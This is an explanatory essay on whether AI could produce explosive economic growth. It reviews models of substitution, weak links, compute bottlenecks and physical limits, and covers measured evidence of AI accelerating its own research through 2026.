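Suppose machines and workers start with equal importance, and the number of workers is fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, a hundred times as many machines almost doubles output, and no number of machines can more than double it. If the elasticity is 2, a hundred times as many machines raises output about 30-fold, and adding more machines can raise it without limit. The threshold between the two cases is an elasticity of 1. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, likewise argues that information technology can produce unbounded growth only if it easily replaces other inputs in production.

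Davidson works out the conditions separately for production and research. The table applies them with φ = −2.1. "Easily" means an elasticity above 1.

| Where machines easily replace people | Does growth keep accelerating? |
|---|---|
| Neither | No, φ would have to be above 1 |
| Production only | Only if there is no fixed input |
| Research only | No, φ would have to be above 0 |
| Both | Yes, if the fixed input's share is below about 24% |

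If the elasticity is exactly 1 and φ = −2, growth accelerates when capital's share of income is above 75% in both production and research. The share is about 40% in recent data, and Davidson thinks it is unlikely to pass 75% within a couple of decades on current trends. He gives this threshold limited weight because it disappears if the elasticity differs even slightly from 1.

A single elasticity for the whole economy is a crude assumption, since machines already do some jobs well and others not at all. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published a model in which output requires many tasks, and none can fully stand in for another. According to Davidson, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily in this model, and a lasting increase requires automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year.

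An extreme case shows how fast automation would have to proceed. Suppose output needs every task in fixed proportions, machines are plentiful, and people move at once to the tasks that machines cannot do. When machines do 90% of tasks, people can concentrate on the other 10%, and output is ten times as high as it would be without automation. Growth then stops until someone automates more. Automating 5% of the remaining tasks each year gives annual growth of about 5%. Annual growth of 30% requires automating 23% of the remaining tasks each year.

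This may explain why two centuries of automation did not produce explosive growth. Machines took over many tasks, but too slowly, and people still had to do the rest. In the model, growth accelerates only if the fraction automated each year keeps rising or machines eventually do everything. Davidson acknowledges that it is generous to assume displaced workers move at once to other tasks. But the model also leaves out ways of reorganising work to avoid tasks that machines cannot do.

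Davidson thinks the speed and breadth of automation are the best guide to whether AI would cause explosive growth. He thinks such growth would require AI that greatly speeds up the automation of a very wide range of tasks in production, research and the adoption of new technology, but not necessarily AI that can replace people perfectly.

Erdil and Besiroglu point out that fast automation could produce explosive growth for a while even without a lasting loop. If it raised output tenfold in just under nine years, growth would average 30% a year. They consider nine objections, including regulation, scarce inputs and a preference for goods made by people. They take regulation seriously, but think it would generally require lasting cooperation between countries to hold growth down. Their main complaint about many of the other objections is that they come without an estimate of how much growth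 the obstacle would still allow. They think widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not.

Davidson's 2021 estimate was lower, at more than 10% overall. He put the chance that advanced AI would arrive in time at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than one-third. Both estimates are personal judgements, not results of the equations.

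### What ancient growth adds to the theory

The conditions above follow from assumptions about production, reinvestment and the difficulty of research, and the estimate of φ uses no data from before the twentieth century. Under these assumptions, a fully automated economy would still accelerate if Garfinkel is right that growth before 1500 was not hyperbolic. Erdil and Besiroglu find the basic argument persuasive even if it explains economic history poorly.

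History provides evidence for some of the theory's assumptions. Kremer's comparison of isolated regions is some evidence that larger populations improve technology faster, which the theory needs if adding researchers of any kind is to speed up progress. Erdil and Besiroglu give some weight to the alternative that institutions mattered more than the number of inventors. If they did, there is less reason to expect much from a large number of AI researchers.

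Davidson also uses history to answer the objection that growth of 30% a year is too far outside past experience. Even China never sustained more than about 10% while it was catching up with richer countries. But world growth has already risen tenfold twice, and Davidson argues that the same reasoning would have wrongly ruled out both rises.

The historical record is not enough to determine whether or when AI will be able to replace researchers, or what B would be for an economy of machines. Children need decades to grow up and take up much of their parents' time, while a factory can make chips in months. But the B of 0.55 from ancient data is well above the values in the table of waiting times. Using the historical curve to predict how fast an AI-driven economy would accelerate means assuming that these differences happen to cancel out.

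### A loop inside AI software

In a narrower version of the argument, AI systems would do the research that improves AI software, and better software would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers. This loop would not require factories, robots or even new chips. The main question is whether it can outpace the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, explains the condition in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* It depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1, software improves exponentially. If r is above 1, each doubling of quality comes sooner than the last, and if r is below 1, each takes longer.

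The value of r, which is ψ/(1 − φ), is about 0.32 for the United States economy as a whole. If AI software were like the average industry and ψ were 1, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the one before, and the loop would quickly fade. The wider economy can accelerate with the same r because output also buys more machines. The narrow loop doesn't include that extra investment, so it can accelerate only if ideas in software get harder to find unusually slowly.

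Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of researchers, is probably above 1, because AI software has likely improved faster than the number of human researchers has grown. If software efficiency doubled every year, for example, while the number of researchers doubled every 18 months, r would be 1.5.

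With an r of 1.5 and a ψ of 1, each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the last. If the first took six months, ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, would take about 26 months, compared with 60 at a constant pace. Forethought thinks that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, even on a fixed stock of chips.

The estimate leaves out factors that matter a lot. It attributes software progress to the number of researchers, although their computing power for experiments was also growing. It is also based on decades when human teams grew gradually, whereas automation could multiply the number of researchers very quickly.

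*Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, published by Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, addresses the second problem. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful parts, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI calls this implausible for very large numbers of researchers. It still expects automated research to cause a technological explosion, but thinks the usual empirical case for one is weaker than it looks.

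The exponent ψ measures how much extra researchers help, but we can estimate only its ratio to 1 − φ from past data. If ψ were half as large for a workforce of millions of AI researchers, r would fall from 1.5 to 0.75 in the software example, and the narrow loop would fade. In the wider loop, which covers the whole economy, the largest share of a fixed input that still allows acceleration would fall from 32% to 16%.

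### Joining the loops

Better AI could add to the narrow loop by designing better chips, which would run the AI researchers who improve both software and chips. Suppose that research effort is proportional to software quality times chip quality, and that each doubling of effort yields 0.8 doublings of software quality and 0.3 doublings of chip quality. Progress would accelerate because the two gains together would double effort another 1.1 times, though neither gain alone would be enough to sustain the acceleration.

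Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) generalize this idea in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, research and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in others, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops are together strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* states a similar condition in terms of money, that a dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

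Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5% automation in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. This is far faster than the decades or centuries in the earlier table, which used a φ for the whole economy and left out the rapid progress of AI. The six years are counted from the full automation of software research, so the result does not give a calendar date for the singularity. In their model, tasks that resist automation do not change the result as long as automation advances fast enough.

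The combined condition still lacks a firm empirical estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists as future work both estimating it with economic feedback included and measuring the returns to research when growth is not steady. Estimates of φ such as −2.1 come from decades of fairly steady growth, but growth would no longer be steady if AI restarted the loop.

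## Bottlenecks and physical limits

The feedback loops between AI, research and output can speed up growth only while nothing else they need runs short. The last premise of the hyperbolic reply is that no such shortage will occur, at least until growth has become very fast. Critics respond that tasks only people can do, or shortages of computing power for experiments, energy or raw materials, could limit growth sooner.

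### Tasks that only people can do

When machines and people start with equal importance and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, unlimited machines can only double output. A formula shows how output approaches this ceiling. If machine work rises to X times its present level while human work stays the same, output compared with today is

output = 1/(0.5/X + 0.5)

Doubling machine work raises output by a third, and increasing it tenfold raises output by 82%.

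If machine work grows by 10% a year forever, the formula becomes the logistic equation, and output follows an S-curve to that ceiling, at twice today's level. Output grows by about 5% a year at first, 2.7% after ten years and 1.2% after twenty. A sceptic can therefore derive an S-curve for the whole economy without assuming that machines ever stop improving.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a general formula for the ceiling:

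ceiling = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is automated work's share of total costs before the machines become unlimited, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which is below 1. The table shows the ceiling as a multiple of today's output. The last column assumes that people originally did all the work and that displaced workers move to the remaining tasks.

| Automated share | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.5, workers move |
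|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 100 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 400 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100% | none | none | none |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, going from 90% to 95% automation raises the ceiling on output by more than automating the first 90% did. Because most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, forecasts depend heavily on how soon machines can do them.

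Jones and Tonetti call tasks that limit total output "weak links". Software makes up about 2% of US output, so with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, unlimited software would raise output by only about 2%. They also consider unlimited automation of half of all paid work, which accounts for about a third of output. That would multiply output by just under 1.2 at an elasticity of 0.3, by 1.5 at 0.5, and by 3.4 at 0.75.

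These gains are small partly because the calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. By a rough calculation, if they moved to the remaining jobs and were as productive there as everyone else, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 48% instead of 19%.

### How long the weak links might last

Jones and Tonetti also built a model in which automation produces ideas, and ideas make more automation worthwhile. They set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3 and φ at −2, and ran the model with two rates of machine improvement.

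If machines improve as they have across US business since 1950, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at constant growth. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth reaches almost 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. This faster scenario already overstates growth in 2020, putting it at 4.2%, about twice the actual rate.

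In both versions, Jones and Tonetti assume an answer to whether machines can eventually do everything. They try one case in which 3% of tasks always need people and another in which none do. With the slower rate of improvement, the two cases look the same for 75 years, so past growth gives little information about which is right.

The rates of improvement are also uncertain. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a measurement they call "heroic". They find that the productivity of machines in US business grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum gap falls to 0.1 points.

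Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links largely explain why economists expect so much less from AI than AI researchers do. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly from expecting automation to arrive earlier than Jones and Tonetti consider. Bayesian Investor gives 13% by 2040 as their fastest case, higher than the figure in their March draft, which they had marked as preliminary. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, still expects the large gains to come late, because people would have to automate the vast majority of weak links first.

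### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus looked in US data for signs that the economy was already escaping such limits. He defined a singularity as growth above 20% a year. He argued that rapid progress in computers need not cause one because "the economy does not run on bits alone".

He first looked at consumer spending. If people spent a rising share of their money on the goods whose prices were falling fastest, the most rapidly improving industries would come to dominate the economy. Across 89 kinds of spending from 1929 to 2012, that share fell instead, but the shift slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

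His other six tests concern production.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the US data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Elasticity close to 1 | Unclear |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
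| Capital is growing ever faster than output | The ratio of capital to output had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Rising, though the share of computers had recently fallen | Positive |
| Productivity is surging outside information technology, a sign of gains that official figures miss | No broad surge | Negative |

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends to see when they would reach the levels that came with rapid growth in his simulation. Capital's share of income would get there around 2100, and information technology's share of capital more than a century from now. In a 2021 revision of the paper, he again concluded that the singularity was not near.

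The negative results are good evidence that no acceleration was under way by the mid-2010s. The projected dates are much weaker evidence, because they come from linear extrapolation of a process that is supposed to accelerate. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth takes about 70 years to become explosive, so most of the tests could stay negative for a long time and then turn positive quickly. The data also end before the current generation of AI systems.

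### Computing power for AI research

Chips are a possible weak link in AI research. Even if AI systems did all the thinking, they would need chips to test their ideas, and the number of chips is fixed in the narrow software loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that training data could run short.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that the prospects for explosive software progress depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. If it is above 1, extra AI researchers can make up for the fixed number of chips, and software progress accelerates without limit if φ + ψ is also above 1. If it is below 1, the chips cap the total research effort, and progress can explode only if φ itself is above 1. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could have caused the explosion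 anyway.

One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This implies an elasticity of about 2.6, which means that researchers and computing power can easily replace each other.

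But AI models also grew. If research depends on experiments close in size to the largest models, the relevant price is the price of a whole experiment, which rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, as they would if they could not do without such experiments. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity is about −0.1. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

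The data, which cover only 27 company-years, are not enough to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Because that assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) bases its argument on the maximum speed that each elasticity implies. The table shows how much faster software could improve with unlimited AI researchers and today's chips, if thinking and computing power matter equally.

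| Elasticity | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | no limit |

An estimate for US manufacturing is about 0.7, which would allow a speed-up of only about six times. Forethought finds any maximum speed-up below ten times implausible, since unlimited researchers could design better experiments, stop failed ones early and learn more from small ones. It also points out that over ten years the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, yet software progress did not slow.

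Forethought thinks the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, computing power would hardly limit the early stages of an intelligence explosion but could stop it later. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software advances alone will, within a year, improve AI as much as a 100,000-fold increase in training computing power would. These estimates are judgements by people who expect AI research to differ from manufacturing, and no experiment has tested them.

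Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill reach a less favourable result in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They assume an elasticity of exactly 1, which imposes no ceiling, and estimate that computing makes up about two-thirds of research spending. Adding researchers without chips then has only a third of the effect of adding both. That cuts all their estimates of r, the returns to software research, to below 1, so the loop fades. They think the data are too poor to rely on this result either. They suggest randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and measuring how much each group discovers.

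Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* identifies a more specific crux, whether improvements that work on small models also work on large ones. If they do, researchers can test ideas with little compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that a handful of innovations whose benefits grow with scale may account for much of the measured progress. Finding more of these might require large experiments.

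*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) considers weak links among research tasks. AI can help research by doing a larger share of the tasks, or by getting more work out of each chip on tasks it can already do. If AI only gets more work out of each chip, the tasks still left to humans hold back research, and if it only takes on more tasks, the same chips have to cover more and more of them.

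An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 on both the share of tasks and work per chip. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second, but the 95% ranges for both extend well below 1. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. People always do some of the research in his model, but an explosion can still occur if their share shrinks fast enough. The model leaves out the chips that experiments need, so 49% is too high if those chips are a bottleneck.

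### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues against the claim that AI systems will improve themselves until they are vastly more intelligent than people. He thinks economic claims weaker than this one deserve separate consideration. An economy could accelerate by running more AI workers of roughly human ability, so his arguments apply less directly to the hyperbolic reply.

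He first argues that growth that keeps accelerating while intelligence rises a thousandfold would be extraordinary, so claiming it will happen requires extraordinary evidence. Davidson's point that the world's growth rate has already risen tenfold twice is a partial answer, but those increases took centuries or millennia.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find, whoever is looking. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) accepts that returns diminish but argues that the growing supply of AI researchers could more than compensate. Roodman makes a similar point about the whole economy. Thorstad replies that even slowly diminishing returns add up over many rounds of improvement.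 The models already include this when φ is constant, so his objection is strongest if φ falls as AI approaches the best possible designs.

Thorstad illustrates bottlenecks with a computer program whose parts all take equal time. If nine-tenths of them become instantaneous, the program runs only ten times faster. Forethought replies that there may be several routes to better AI, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. Thorstad also argues that physical limits are already slowing chip progress, since the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across. A software loop could continue without better chips, but only until software reached its own limits.

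Finally, he argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

The choice of scale affects this argument. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad invited defenders to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizon is now a candidate. But companies also increased computing power exponentially over the same period, so the time horizon does not show that AI could keep improving at that rate without more chips.

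Thorstad then examines two philosophers' arguments for an explosion. David Chalmers suggests that more intelligent designers produce proportionally more intelligent machines, and gives Alan Turing's invention of the computer as an example. Thorstad replies that one case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, is weak evidence about later progress. Nick Bostrom lists ways in which an early human-level AI might quickly improve, such as simplifying a computer emulation of a brain. Thorstad accepts that the first gains could be fast but sees no reason to expect that pace to last long. His criticism fairly shows that these arguments are incomplete, but it does not show that AI progress must slow near the human level.

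### How high the physical ceiling is

Karnofsky's essay *This Can't Go On* shows that even ordinary growth must eventually stop. At 2% a year, the economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size in 8,200 years. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

Karnofsky concludes that the growth we are used to belongs to a brief and unusual period, which could end in stagnation, explosion or collapse. This is a good reason not to treat 2% growth as permanent. But it does not make an explosion more likely than stagnation, since growth could fade over the next few centuries.

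Energy sets a nearer limit. Humanity uses roughly 19 trillion watts on average, and sunlight reaches the Earth at about 174,000 trillion watts, roughly 9,000 times as much, which leaves room for about 13 doublings. If energy use grew in step with output, it would reach the limit in about 300 years at 3% annual growth and in about 35 years at 30%.

Whether explosive growth comes before that limit depends on the scale exponent B. With a lower B, output has to rise much further before growth speeds up tenfold, from 3% a year to 30%. The last three rows use values from the model in which machines do all the production and research.

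| B | Assumptions | Rise in output before growth reaches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Roodman's historical estimate | 66-fold |
| 0.39 | φ = 0.5, fixed input's share 10% | 380-fold |
| 0.20 | φ = −2.1, no fixed input | 126,000-fold |
| 0.14 | φ = −2.1, fixed input's share 10% | 9 million-fold |

In the last two rows, the economy would need more energy than the Earth receives from the Sun long before growth became explosive. B has to be above about 0.25 for explosive growth to come first, or above about 0.12 if the arrival of AI workers immediately raises growth to 10%.

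Output can grow faster than energy use. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for a given amount of computation has fallen by a factor of about 10 trillion since ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s, and argues that smaller and more efficient machines could overcome the physical limits on growth. Computing is an unusually favourable example, because meals and houses cannot shrink in the same way. People could also raise the energy limit by collecting sunlight in space, since the Sun gives off about 2 billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth.

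The limit could also be lower in practice. At about 90 times today's energy use, heat from nuclear power would warm the planet roughly as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Collecting sunlight on Earth would add less heat but take up a lot of land and sea.

### Growth that destroys its own resources

A fixed resource slows growth, but a resource that growth depletes can make the economy shrink. Roodman simulated this by changing one part of his economic model so that natural resources decline as output rises.

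The economy takes off as before, and the faster it grows, the faster it uses up resources. Production multiplies the inputs together, so output falls towards zero as resources run out. The other inputs, such as capital and technology, then get too little reinvestment and collapse too.

With this kind of production function, shortages reduce output only gradually at first. If resources have a 10% share of production, losing half of them cuts output by about 7%. A collapse therefore requires almost complete exhaustion, and a society that never invests enough in restoring or replacing what it uses. The simulation shows that acceleration can lead to collapse, but not how likely that is.

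### Delays and deliberate limits

Other constraints would slow growth without lowering the final ceiling. Thorstad points out that better hardware requires mines, factories, equipment and power supplies, and that people cannot make all of these thousands of times faster overnight. A lag that recurs in every round of reinvestment can slow growth substantially. If an economy could grow by 30% a year when new machines were ready at once, a two-year wait for each machine would cut growth to about 20%, and a five-year wait to about 14%. Growth could still speed up if better technology shortened the wait or made the machines more productive.

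Governments could also slow growth by restricting AI research, data centre construction or the use of AI at work. Companies could hold back for reasons such as safety. Licensing rules that require a human doctor or lawyer would preserve weak links that AI could otherwise remove.

Deliberate limits on growth would have to cover most of the world to last. If a country with 5% of world output allowed growth of 30% a year while everyone else stayed at 3%, it would produce half of the world's output within 13 years.

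## Measured signs of acceleration so far

### What the data would have to show

If AI has begun to restart the loop, doubling times should keep shrinking as the level rises. This should happen first in AI research, where AI systems already do some of the work, and later in world output, which depends on many other things.

A single speed-up is not enough to show hyperbolic growth. The table shows doubling times, in months, for three hypothetical quantities. In the hyperbolic case, each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before.

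| Pattern | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| One step to a faster rate | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

The last two quantities each take about 24 months to complete their first four doublings. With noisy data, only the fifth and sixth doublings would distinguish them.

The cause of a speed-up matters too, because AI can improve faster without any help from AI if companies spend more and more on chips and staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, therefore asks whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the computing power used for training stopped growing. Progress would keep speeding up if a 1% improvement in AI algorithms raised the amount of further improvement per year by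 more than 1%, which is equivalent to a scale exponent B above zero.

### A faster pace, then a steady one

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests of AI models into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

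These points can be converted into doubling times. Cunningham and his co-authors use an estimate that the index rises by 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of 2.72, or about 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so the two together make up "effective compute". By this conversion, the doubling time of effective compute was about seven months before April 2024 and has been a little under four months since.

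The doubling time has not visibly shrunk again. The best score in Epoch AI's table rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025), and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). The scores have margins of error of a few points, so the pace could have increased by up to about 40% between the two periods without showing up in these figures, but a second doubling of the pace would probably have shown up.

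Growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency is enough to explain how fast the index is rising. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and his co-authors, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. Together these would raise the index by 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than it has actually risen. The compute figures are uncertain after 2024, but the comparison is no evidence that AI's own contribution is already driving the index upwards.

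Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well eight kinds of curve predict four measures of AI capability. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, and repeated this as it added later models. On three of the measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models began with a one-off jump and was two to three times as steep as the other.

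This favours a single step, but not decisively, because several accelerating curves also predicted each measure well. One of the eight curves was a hyperbola, but the researchers fitted it to measures that are already roughly logarithmic, so it represents far more explosive growth than the hyperbolic growth of world output. Ordinary hyperbolic growth would bend upwards more gently on these scales, and none of the eight curves has exactly that shape. The fitted hyperbola's poor performance against the two straight lines is therefore only weak evidence against ordinary hyperbolic growth.

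The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML test, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not aimed their recent training at such conditions. The three measures that showed acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer and training by trial and error works well, so the acceleration may not extend to other work.

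### Time horizons at the edge of measurement

METR's time horizons come closer to the hyperbolic pattern. Epoch AI finds that they began growing 40% faster in October 2024, which would shorten METR's original doubling time of seven months to five. The horizon then rose from 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos in March 2026, which implies a doubling every three and a half months or less. Taken at face value, these doubling times look like the start of a shrinking series.

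The last figure depends on only two models, one of which, Claude Mythos, is at the limit of what METR can measure reliably. Its true horizon could be much longer, which would make the doubling time even shorter, or the measurement could be wrong. Finding out whether the next doubling was faster still would require longer tasks. The failure of Ge and colleagues' S-curve does not show that the trend is hyperbolic.

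Other tests have also become too easy to measure further progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one in which an AI system must reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. Scores on such a test must level off even if the systems improve faster than before.

### What the developers report about themselves

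Direct evidence of a research loop must come mostly from inside the companies. Anthropic published the most detailed figures, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates in more than 90% of the work, doing large parts of a task under close direction. It is not fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured.

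IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic made the index. Staff sampled about 15,000 tasks from the company's July 2026 internal records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model assigned the grades, so an Anthropic model was grading the work of Anthropic's models. Because the tasks were drawn from July, they may also fit February's work less well.

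The doubling-time test also doesn't work for the index, because the index is a share. It doubled more than four times in six months, but it can double less than twice more before reaching 100%. The amount of work left for people is more informative. If tasks that Claude leads took no human time, and staff moved immediately to the remaining tasks, the same number of people could do about a third more work. Claude's help with the other tasks would add to this, and time spent supervising would reduce it.

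Anthropic's figures for code show a larger change. Tom's Hardware reports that by June 2026 Claude wrote over 80% of the code added to the company's own software, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But lines of code measure volume, and an AI system may write more of them than a person would for the same job. The Decoder reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which is the kind of weak link that Jones and Tonetti describe.

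OpenAI's figures show a steep rise in its researchers' use of AI. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces a chart of the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents. Spending was close to zero in February 2026, about $150 in June, slightly higher in July, and roughly $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that the last rise began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. In July the company also reported that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Researchers probably would not use this much computing power if it did not help them, but spending is an input to research and could rise much faster than the results.

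All of these numbers rose steeply while the ECI stayed on a linear trend. AI's help may so far only be offsetting the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Its effect on the ECI may also be delayed, since most of the increase came in 2026 and the models that benefit from it may not be out yet.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and his co-authors tried to measure how far the loop is from sustaining itself. They multiply three quantities:

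- how much AI algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort, which is the r of the software loop
- how many ECI points a given improvement in algorithms adds
- how much each ECI point raises research effort

If the product of the three quantities is above 1, progress accelerates without outside help. They use 1 for the first quantity because algorithms have improved about threefold a year while staff and chips for experiments have also grown about threefold a year. The second is the 6.5 mentioned above. The third is almost unknown, so they calculate that it would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point, for progress to accelerate.

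Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 along with Anthropic's first coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would require a nearly twelvefold gain. Cunningham and his co-authors conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger.

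The conclusion is sensitive to how fast algorithms are improving. A newer estimate puts the improvement at tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. If research inputs still grew threefold, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7% per point, below the 9% that Anthropic's staff implied. But the fourfold gain behind that 9% is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over the same 16 points would be only 2% to 4% per point.

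Research also needs chips, so making researchers more productive raises total research effort by a smaller proportion. By one estimate, researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training models. If salaries make up the same share of research costs, a fourfold gain in researchers' productivity raises total effort by only about 60%, or 3% per point, which is well below even the lower threshold.

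In a July 2026 METR note on an earlier version of the paper, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft (METR, 2026). They do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

The third quantity is probably rising too. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, while models from 2025 did so 50% of the time. An average over 16 points could therefore understate the effect of the latest point. Determining whether the 15% threshold is close would require repeated measurements, preferably from experiments that give some teams a better model than others.

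Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. If AI speeds up only one part of model training, overall progress accelerates until the other parts limit it, and then slows down. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double its efficiency. Such a temporary "growth spurt" would produce several successively shorter doubling times and could be mistaken for the start of hyperbolic growth.

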